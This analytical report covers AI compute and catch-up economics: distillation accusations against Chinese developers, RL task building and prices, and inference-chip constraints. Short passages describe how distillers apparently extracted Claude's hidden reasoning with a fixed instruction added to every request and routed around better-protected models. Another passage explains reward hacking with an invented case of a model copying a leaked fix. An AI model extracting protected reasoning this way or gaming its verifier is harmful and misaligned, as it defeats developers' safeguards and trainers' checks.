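Final training runs account for only about 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending, according to Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI and MiniMax. If published methods made all the other spending unnecessary, a follower would need roughly 4 to 10 times less R&D compute. The real saving must be smaller, because some of the other spending goes on data and on models that developers never release, and because leaders keep many of their best methods secret.

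A follower reproducing DeepSeek's R1 could copy both methods and outputs. With the published method, it could skip training R1-Zero, the most expensive part of the project. But DeepSeek used R1-Zero's solutions to prepare R1's first fine-tuning data, so the follower would need another source of solutions. It could generate them with R1-Zero or R1, since DeepSeek released both models.

### The accusations of 2026

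Several US developers say Chinese competitors have been copying their models' outputs on a very large scale. In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on US developers' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

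In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports. The totals grew again in September with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these figures from it:

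| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | June and July |

These numbers are large compared with the sets of traces that are known to work. Just 1% of Alibaba's exchanges would make 1.5 million training examples, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used for its distilled models. But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to build training infrastructure, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own users' requests on to Claude.

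The US government went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development, and infers this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because the advisory cites billions of tokens, whereas DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Billions of tokens could replace a good deal of RL but not pretraining. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

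The Chinese government has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the US uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to slow China down. Alibaba hadn't answered Chen and Zhang's request for comment. Critics also note that US developers face accusations of using other people's work without permission, though this doesn't affect how much compute distillation saves.

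US companies may also copy from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

### DeepSeek's denial about R1

DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Two outside researchers found this fairly convincing, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but other groups' attempts to replicate R1 suggested to him that DeepSeek's method worked well enough without such examples.

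DeepSeek acknowledges that V3 copied indirectly from OpenAI's models, because its pretraining text included web pages with many of their answers. DeepSeek says it didn't add these on purpose. To test RL without this help, it trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1, with about 10,000 steps of RL. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore teach long reasoning without a reasoning model to copy, although the score is far below the 55.5% that DeepSeek's distilled 7B model achieved.

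The US advisory contradicts the denial, since it says DeepSeek used distilled data to train R1 and V3. However, most of the models it lists as sources came out after the original V3 and R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, for example, while Claude 3.7 appeared in February and GPT-5 in August. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the originals, and the advisory may rest on evidence that the agencies can't publish. DeepSeek's denial also covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI in R1, and doesn't answer the 2026 accusations about Claude.

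### Can leaders prevent it?

Leaders can hide their models' reasoning, which is the most valuable part of an output for training. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its models' chains of thought since o1. But according to Infobae, Anthropic says that Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to every request, and that Moonshot and Zhipu extracted it in other ways. Even without the reasoning, a follower can use a leader's final answers to check its own model's attempts. In its February letter, OpenAI said Chinese developers had moved from extracting chains of thought to more complex methods that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and preference training.

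The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for suspicious use, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to share what they find. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would force a follower to check its data more carefully. The follower could use tests to catch wrong programs and numbers, but weaker explanations would be harder to spot.

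Such defences probably do more to make copying harder than to prevent it. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, whose protections were harder to get around, and turned to Opus 4.6 instead. Followers can also buy logs of other people's conversations, which Tom's Hardware describes as hard to stop because the original users had legitimate accounts. If a somewhat weaker model can be the better teacher, as in OpenThoughts, followers can still get much of the benefit when only the newest model is protected.

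### How much of the total bill copying removes

Copying traces can reduce a follower's total training compute only by the share that RL would have taken, even if the traces take no compute to obtain. If the follower would have used 5% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, as DeepSeek did with R1 in chip-hours, replacing all of that RL cuts the total by about 5%. If it would have used equal amounts for both, replacing all of the RL cuts the total by half, and a hundredfold reduction in RL compute cuts it by just under half.

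Copying matters more for a follower that lacks the compute to do the RL itself. Based on DeepSeek's figures, a developer with a good 32B base model could get within about 7 points of R1 on AIME with a few thousand GPU-hours of fine-tuning. It would still depend on the leader for the next improvement, and would have to wait until it could query the leader's new model.

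## What does reinforcement learning need besides chips?

RL also needs tasks that the model can solve some of the time, and a reliable way to check its attempts. Developers can buy such tasks for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars each, or have models generate them for much less, though the quality of generated tasks varies. A follower that gets more chips but no more tasks will probably gain less from RL than one would expect from the extra compute.

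### From bug report to reward

An environment is the setting in which a model acts, including its tools and the files or programs it changes. A task adds a starting state, an instruction and a verifier, which gives the result a score called the reward.

Suppose, in an invented example, that an online shop charged customers twice if they pressed the payment button twice. The shop's programmers fixed the bug long ago, but they kept the old version of the code. Someone could turn it into an RL task like this:

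| Part | In this task |
| --- | --- |
| Starting state | A container (a packaged copy of the code and all the software it needs) from just before the fix |
| Instruction | The original bug report |
| Tools | A command line and a text editor |
| Verifier | 123 tests: 3 that fail on the old code and pass after the fix, and 120 that pass on both |
| Reward | 1 if all 123 tests pass, otherwise 0 |

For each attempt, the training system starts a fresh copy of the container. The model reads the bug report, finds the payment code, edits it and tries out the change. When the model stops, the verifier runs the 123 tests. If the change prevents the second charge but breaks refunds, some of the 120 older tests fail and the reward is 0. The system collects perhaps 16 attempts before it updates the model.

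*GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer Zhipu, describes how to build such tasks in bulk. Zhipu collects real bug reports together with the changes that fixed them, and filters out the poor ones. Software then installs each project, works out how to run its tests, and identifies which tests should pass only after the fix and which should pass both before and after it. Data companies also pay large sums for private companies' code for the same purpose, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.

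For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. They found that a coding environment often contains only one task, while a copy of an office program such as Excel can support hundreds. Developers can also combine environments. For example, SemiAnalysis describes a software task that changes halfway through, when the model gets a Slack message requesting a different feature.

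### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A pass-or-fail task teaches the most when the model succeeds about half the time. Suppose that it succeeds with probability p, so the average reward is also p. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a success has an advantage of about 1 − p and a failure about −p. The average squared advantage is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

which is the variance of the reward. It is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds.

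| Success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 81% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 15% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Some versions of GRPO, including the one Tan and colleagues used, divide the advantages by their standard deviation, which strengthens the signal from rare successes.

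Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. As the model improves, more of the tasks in a set therefore become too easy to be useful, even if it never trains on the same task twice.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to sort lists of numbers. When they used only short lists, the model eventually sorted every one correctly and stopped learning. When they included very long lists, it kept learning, but most problems were too hard to be useful. The model learned better when they started with short lists and lengthened them each time it reached 90% accuracy.

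Unsuitable tasks also waste compute. A training system can discard problems on which all attempts got the same reward, but only after generating those attempts. If a fifth of the problems give mixed rewards, it has to try five problems, on average, for each one it can use.

### When the verifier is wrong

RL reinforces whatever earns reward, including cheating. In the shop example, the container might accidentally include later versions of the code, letting the model copy the fix. If 2% of attempts fixed the bug honestly and 6% copied the fix, three-quarters of rewarded attempts would be copies, and training would mostly teach the model to look for a fix to copy. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One founder said achieving this takes many rounds of checking.

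A verifier can also reject correct work, for example because a test requires a function name that the instruction never mentioned. In training, such a task would penalise good solutions along with bad ones. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark after finding substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. OpenAI had chosen tasks that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

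### Does RL run out of tasks?

The clearest evidence that a lack of new problems can limit reinforcement learning comes from a small model. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already trained for more than 20,000 H100 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems when its progress levelled off. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six tests by 0.49 points. Zeng and colleagues instead trained it on 400 new environments, which raised the average by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, over 20 times as much improvement per GPU-hour. Some of the difference may come from the new environments' adjustable difficulty.

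Zeng and colleagues also trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with all else held equal. Each increase improved accuracy on 50 environments the models had never seen. Even one environment could generate unlimited problems, so the gains came from more varied problems rather than a larger supply of them.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) further separates the effects of environments, tasks and attempts. It kept the number of attempts and updates constant when varying environments or tasks, and total tokens changed by less than 4%. Adding environments helped most, followed by adding tasks, and collecting more attempts helped least, even though it used up to 32 times as many tokens. With only a few environments, extra tasks brought almost no gain.

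More environments can also make a model worse. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), which trained agents that work with images as well as text, the success rate on familiar environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. On unfamiliar ones, it peaked at 36.4% with 60 and fell to 23.6% with 160. Each environment supplied the same number of training examples, so agents with more environments also trained on more examples. A method for selecting environments did better than using them all. A follower therefore can't make up for badly chosen tasks by collecting more of them.

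Repeating tasks works up to a point. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant and found that training 25 times on a small set of mathematics problems worked about as well as training once on a set 25 times as large. At 100 passes, the models overfitted, adapting so closely to the repeated problems that they did worse on new ones.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a much lower limit. A second pass over 363 agent tasks brought no improvement, and a third made the model worse. The model had already trained on successful solutions to the same tasks before RL started, which may explain why more passes stopped helping so early. Tan and colleagues also tested only mathematical skill, whereas an agent has to work with many kinds of software. The number of useful passes probably depends on both the model's earlier training and the variety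 of the tasks.

### What developers pay

Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Reported price |
| --- | --- |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

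Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments, estimates that developers use about $2,400 of compute to train on each task. At that rate, buying a task costs between 8% and 83% as much as the compute used to train on it. Mechanize benefits from a high estimate, which makes expensive tasks look worthwhile, but a faulty task does waste the compute used on it.

Simple mathematics problems are much cheaper. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K, an open set of about 103,000 problems, cost $138,000 and took 127,000 GPU-hours to build, or about $1.34 and 1.2 GPU-hours per problem. The set took nearly as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used to train R1, so a developer may need a lot of compute to prepare tasks as well as to train on them.

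Figures for total spending are less reliable and cover different things:

- Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite.
- Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions of dollars a year, but expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026.
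- OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030, according to ForkLog.

Leading developers don't usually say how many tasks they use. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, if none of the money went to building environments. Leading developers still spend much less on tasks than on chips. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026.

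The sellers include specialist start-ups such as Mechanize and older data companies such as Surge AI, Turing and Mercor. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to a financial document described in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). In July 2026, Mercor moved further into environments by buying Deeptune, as reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026). AI developers are also building more of their own tasks, which avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret.

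Finding experts is easier than checking their work. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling up was the biggest bottleneck. Chinese developers have started to measure what they gain from purchased data and to blacklist suppliers whose data is poor, according to 硅星人Pro.

### Can models write the tasks?

Models can write tasks cheaply. For *ClawEnvKit* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 1,040 environments for $80, or about 8 cents each, with automatic checks that discarded faulty ones. A person needs hours to write each task. But a task that runs properly may still teach the model little.

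One way to get a reliable verifier is to start from the answer. Zeng and colleagues' program chooses a mathematical function, calculates its derivative and has the model recover the function, so the program never has to do the harder task of integration. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for office-type tasks. Software creates a database and tools, picks a sequence of tool calls that works, and writes a task that this sequence solves.

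Existing programs can also supply the answer. In *ProgramGym* (2026), the model gets a finished program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. These tasks are much longer than fixing one bug.

In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of generated environments from zero to 1,978 raised the average score on four agent tests from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains shrank after about 500 environments. If the models with more environments also trained for longer, some of the improvement came from the extra compute.

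The main objection to using AI-generated environments is their quality. Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading models of 2025 design environments, but the instructions were often ambiguous and the verifiers unreliable, so they built all 400 by hand. Newer models may do better. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that there are many buggy, AI-written copies of websites that are useless for training. Generated environments also tend to be too tidy. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) points out that real tools and users are imperfect, so a model trained only in idealised settings is poorly prepared for them.

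### Work without a simple test

No program can determine whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so developers pay professionals to write detailed criteria. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of what makes an answer ideal, with each task taking hours.

A model can then judge attempts against the list. If an investment report meets seven of ten criteria, for example, it might earn a reward of 0.7. Partial credit makes it less likely that all attempts get the same score, so the model being trained can learn from more tasks. But the judging model uses compute, as Wilhelm and Kao's accounting shows, and the model being trained may learn to get higher scores without doing better work.

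Some checks can be partly automated. According to *GLM-5*, Zhipu's environment for making slides displays the finished slides and checks their layout. This can catch overlapping text but not a weak argument. Zeng and colleagues consider RL on such tasks an open research problem, partly because the difficulty of the tasks is hard to control.

### Who has the advantage?

Leaders can afford exclusive tasks and teams to check them, and they can learn from their customers. Barber and Denain note that the coding company Cursor can build tasks from its users' data, and that leading developers have partnerships with companies such as Shopify and Benchling, which know their own software best. A leader may also have an unreleased model that writes better tasks than any model a follower can use.

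Followers can often buy the same tasks, though, because a supplier can sell another copy at almost no cost. ChinaTalk found at least nine US companies that sell training data to Chinese developers. It also reports that Chinese developers have bought the same products US developers use, because they know those products work. Even when a contract forbids resale, the supplier can apply what it learned to the next customer's order.

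Older tasks may also suit a follower better than they suit the leader. If the leader's model solves a task 95% of the time, the variance of its reward is about 0.05. If the follower's model solves it 40% of the time, the variance is 0.24, about five times as high. ChinaTalk adds that tasks lose value as models improve, which gives suppliers a reason to sell them widely early on.

Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the total covers more than RL environments. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the figure comes from two entrepreneurs who relied on market estimates by Tencent and ByteDance executives. If it is right, each developer spends an average of about $83 million, a twelfth of what OpenAI planned to spend in 2025.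 But if OpenAI paid the premium for exclusive rights on every task and the Chinese developers never did, OpenAI's budget would buy only about two to three times as many tasks as the average Chinese developer's.

Followers have other sources too. Zeng and colleagues released their environments, and Prime Intellect runs an open collection aimed at smaller developers (Dataconomy, 2025). Stolen data may be another source. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, hackers claimed in March 2026 to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, and someone reportedly offered it for sale for $1 million. Mercor pays its contractors more than that every day, but it is unclear how much of the stolen data would be useful for training.

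Cheaper expert labour could also help. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to experts, so a supplier that paid half the wages and had the same other costs could charge a third less. 硅星人Pro reports Chinese prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a piece of work. These aren't clearly below US prices, though the products differ. A government could help more by paying for a shared collection of tasks, since several developers could train on it.

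Leaders therefore probably have an advantage in the newest and hardest tasks, while older ones spread to followers. US policy could change this. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) reports that the American advocacy group CASE wants targeted restrictions on sales of training data to Chinese developers.

### More chips, same tasks

Suppose a follower gets ten times as many chips for RL but no new tasks. If its model already solves most of the existing tasks, the extra compute will help little, as with ProRL. If many tasks are still too hard, the follower can make more attempts at each. For a task the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, going from 16 attempts to 160 raises the chance of at least one success from 1.6% to 15%.

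The follower could also use the chips to pretrain a larger model, since Tan and colleagues found that larger models learned more from the same number of problems. If the follower has a model that writes good tasks, it could instead use the chips to generate new ones.

If leaders keep the best tasks to themselves, a follower's extra chips are worth more in pretraining and inference than in RL. If the follower can buy tasks freely, it can fix the shortage mostly with money and time. At Mechanize's rate, $1 billion of RL compute would be enough for about 420,000 tasks, which would cost another $80 million to $830 million. The upper figure is well above what the six largest Chinese developers together reportedly spend with US data companies in a year.

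## What does a smaller stock of inference chips cost a follower?

A follower with few inference chips can still produce good answers, but not many. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for training and 70 for inference, while a follower has 10 and uses 8 for training and 2 for inference.

| Use | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 30 | 8 | 3.75:1 |
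| Inference | 70 | 2 | 35:1 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 10:1 |

The training ratio mainly affects how good each model is. At 3.75 to 1, the follower has a little over half an order of magnitude less training compute. The inference ratio affects how much work the models can do, including how many users they serve, how many agents run at once and how many experiments those agents carry out. If both use the same compute per task, the follower completes one task for every 35 the leader completes.

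If the follower makes up for weaker training with longer thinking, it completes even fewer tasks. If each order of magnitude of training compute takes one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute to replace, making up a 3.75-fold training deficit takes about 4 to 14 times as much inference compute per task. The follower would then complete one task for every 130 to 490 the leader completes.

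The ratio between the leader's and the follower's compute in any one kind of work depends on how each divides its inference units. Suppose the leader uses 60 of its 70 units for customers and 10 for its own research agents. A follower that gives both its units to research agents is outnumbered only 5:1 in research, but has none left for paying customers.

A follower can also skip training and download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters. If the follower then uses all ten units for inference, the inference ratio drops from 35:1 to 7:1. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that free parameters are worth less when a model uses a lot of inference compute, because whoever runs the model still has to pay for that compute. The same applies to stolen parameters. The exception is a user who needs only a few very good answers, such as someone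 seeking help with a weapon.

### Equal spending on training and inference

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference. It assumes that with ten times as much training compute, a model needs only a tenth of the inference compute to give users the same performance. A developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference uses 101 in total. If it trains with 10 instead, it needs only 10 for inference, and the total falls to 20.

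The best split changes with the exchange rate. If one OOM of training compute replaces c OOM of inference compute, training's best share is c/(1 + c). This is the same rule as for splitting a budget between pretraining and RL.

If c is 2, for example, a developer with 300 zettaFLOP should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. If it started with 150 for each, it could raise training by 0.1 OOM and cut inference by 0.2 OOM, which would keep performance the same and lower the total to 283 zettaFLOP. The same change from the 200/100 split would raise the total to 315 zettaFLOP.

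For values of c from 1 to 2, the best share of compute for training is 50% to 67%. The follower in the example uses 80% for training and the leader 30%, but neither loses much. The follower uses 5% to 25% more compute than it would need for the same results with the best split, and the leader uses 9% to 33% more.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **The exchange still works.** If a developer has already used every way of saving inference compute through extra training, inference could take most of its budget. Epoch AI considers this the most plausible way for its conclusion to fail.
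- **The developer can predict demand.** It has to choose the size of a training run before it knows how many people will use the model.
- **A unit of compute costs the same in both uses.** In practice, memory may limit inference more than training, and compute bought later tends to be cheaper.

The split between training and inference also depends on what counts as training. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 was between inference and all R&D. If final training runs took only about a tenth of R&D, as Denain and Wu estimate, inference took roughly ten times as much as final runs.

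A follower that publishes its parameters has a good reason to use most of its chips for training, because other companies and users supply much of the inference compute.

### Ten times the chips, more than ten times the output

Extra compute lets a developer run more copies of a model and also train a better one. In an analysis of increasing returns, Epoch AI combines the two effects in one formula:

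output = constant × I × T^c

Here I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is the exchange rate from above. The formula follows from two assumptions: twice as many copies produce twice as much output, and a developer can divide T by any number x and keep its output the same by multiplying I by x^c. Reducing T to one unit therefore raises the inference compute needed to I × T^c, and output is proportional to that by the first assumption.

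Suppose c is 1 and a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP each for training and inference. Doubling either doubles output. Doubling both quadruples output, although total compute only doubles. A tenfold increase in both raises output 100-fold, or 1,000-fold if c is 2.

For the leader and follower above, the formula gives these output ratios:

| c | Splits in the example | Best split for both |
| --- | --- | --- |
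| 1 | 131:1 | 100:1 |
| 1.5 | 254:1 | 316:1 |
| 2 | 492:1 | 1,000:1 |

The follower's heavy spending on training helps it most when c is high, since a better model then saves more inference compute.

These ratios apply to tasks where better training keeps reducing the inference compute needed. On a simple task that both models already do well with the same effort, the ratio is 35:1. Epoch AI expects the increasing returns to end eventually, because every product takes some minimum amount of compute. The exchange also works only over a few orders of magnitude, but the argument depends on it only while the ratio of training to inference stays within certain limits.

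The value of the output may also grow more slowly than the quantity. The formula assumes stable prices, but a large increase in supply would usually lower them. In research, a hundred copies may repeat each other's work, so research output probably grows more slowly than the number of copies.

### Do the costs of longer thinking last?

Ord argues that progress through inference is much less valuable than equal progress through pretraining, because developers have to pay for longer thinking at every use. The first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than human workers for a while. Users can limit the cost by varying the effort, for example by using 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question.

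In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agrees that the costs can be large at first but doubts that they last. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

The main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of only about 3. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about 5 over a full year, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

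The cost falls as developers distil large models into smaller ones, train models to reason more briefly, and generate each token with less computation or memory. Newer chips also provide more FLOP per dollar.

The trend is uncertain. Another summary by Epoch AI gives a range of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the performance level, but the reply treats its earlier price data as weak evidence because they don't account for reasoning models. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and models below some size may not work well as general agents.

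Ord and Epoch AI address partly different questions, since Epoch AI tracks the cost of a fixed level of capability over time, while Ord is concerned with the cost of the newest capability. If every new improvement needs long reasoning at first, users at the frontier keep paying high prices even though each older level gets cheaper. The high cost is therefore temporary for any one task, but it can last for a developer that always wants to offer the best performance.

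### Serving last year's capability

A follower with few inference chips can make up for much of the shortfall by serving last year's capability, because the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Suppose the leader serves the newest capability, which takes about as much compute per task as the newest capability did a year ago. If the compute needed for last year's capability has since fallen by a factor of 5 to 10, the follower can serve it to between one-seventh and two-sevenths as many users as the leader has, instead of one thirty-fifth.

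The actual lag may be shorter. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that leading Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind American ones. Over that time, costs would fall by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5, so the follower could serve one user for every 10 to 15 of the leader's.

These numbers probably make the follower's position look somewhat better than it is. Epoch AI's figure of 5 to 10 times is a fall in dollar cost, and part of that fall comes from cheaper chips that a follower may not be able to buy. The leader can also offer last year's capability just as cheaply, so the fleet ratio in that market is still 35:1. But customers who need only last year's capability may not care how many others the leader could serve.

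Customers who need frontier models may have to pay more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects a shortage, especially for agents that work through long texts, and expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models. A follower with an efficient model could win some of those users, but its small stock of chips would limit how many.

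### Why reinforcement learning needs inference chips

A small inference fleet also slows training, because generating rollouts for RL is inference work. Generation accounts for only about a quarter of the FLOP in RL, but it can take most of the time. For example, if the chips reach 5% of their peak speed when generating and 30% when updating the model (invented but plausible figures), generation takes two-thirds of the chip-hours. Moving generation to other chips would let the training chips do three times as much RL, as long as the other chips could keep up.

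The speed difference comes from memory. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory for each one. When the model reads a prompt or trains on existing text, the chip can process many tokens each time it reads the parameters. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* therefore distinguishes prefill, in which the model reads the prompt, from decoding, in which it writes the answer. Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data, largely limits the speed of decoding.

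Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the Ascend 950PR at 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations and 1.6 trillion bytes of memory traffic per second. If each parameter takes one byte, generating a single answer takes two operations per byte read, which uses about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Generating roughly 300 answers at once could use all of it, but the chip also has to store and read separate data about the earlier text of each answer. In long agent tasks, memory may run out before there are enough answers to use all the arithmetic capacity.

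A chip with half the arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth might therefore take twice as long to pretrain a model and hardly any longer to write rollouts. A newer chip isn't always better for writing rollouts, since Huawei's older 910C has twice the memory bandwidth of the 950PR. Huawei offers two kinds of memory for the 950 series because, it says, training and the different stages of inference need different amounts of computing power and memory.

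Rollouts don't depend on each other, so a follower can generate them on chips in several places. But it has to send the new parameters to all of them regularly, and each copy of a trillion-parameter model is a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the chips that generate rollouts and those that update the model may compute different probabilities for the same token, which can make training less stable.

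DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much training can depend on inference. According to Ord, it played 25,000 games against itself per round, running its network thousands of times to search for each move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process. After 29 million games, the network played at a professional level even without search. Ord hadn't seen developers succeed with this cycle in language models. But developers already use inference to create training data, and a follower with fewer inference chips can create less of it.

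### What Horinger can do

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of what Chinese chips can provide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, its power use at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. The cost for the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, based on Epoch AI's figures of $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents.

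Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in a November 2026 summary that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Colossus 2 will grow too.

According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power it could support, and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. It estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Xataka also cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would have only 40% of the compute of one using Nvidia's chips. However, China has plenty of electricity and is mainly short of chips.

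The 7% figure is a better measure of Horinger's value for training than for inference. An H100-equivalent counts 8-bit operations per second, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this leaves out memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software. To address this, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Using the index and chip sales data, Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute.

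Because of that difference, the fleet of a follower that can't buy the newest systems may fall behind in agent work nearly twice as fast as a count of H100-equivalents would suggest. SemiAnalysis found a similar effect when it ran DeepSeek's V4-Pro on two generations of Nvidia systems. Based on its specifications, the newer system should have done at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar, but it did up to 2.31 times as much, largely because its extra memory allowed a more efficient arrangement that didn't fit on the older system.

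### Which chips go where

China's developers can use different chips for different stages. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Chinese chips are easier to adopt for inference. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that they already run popular models and are beginning to train some.

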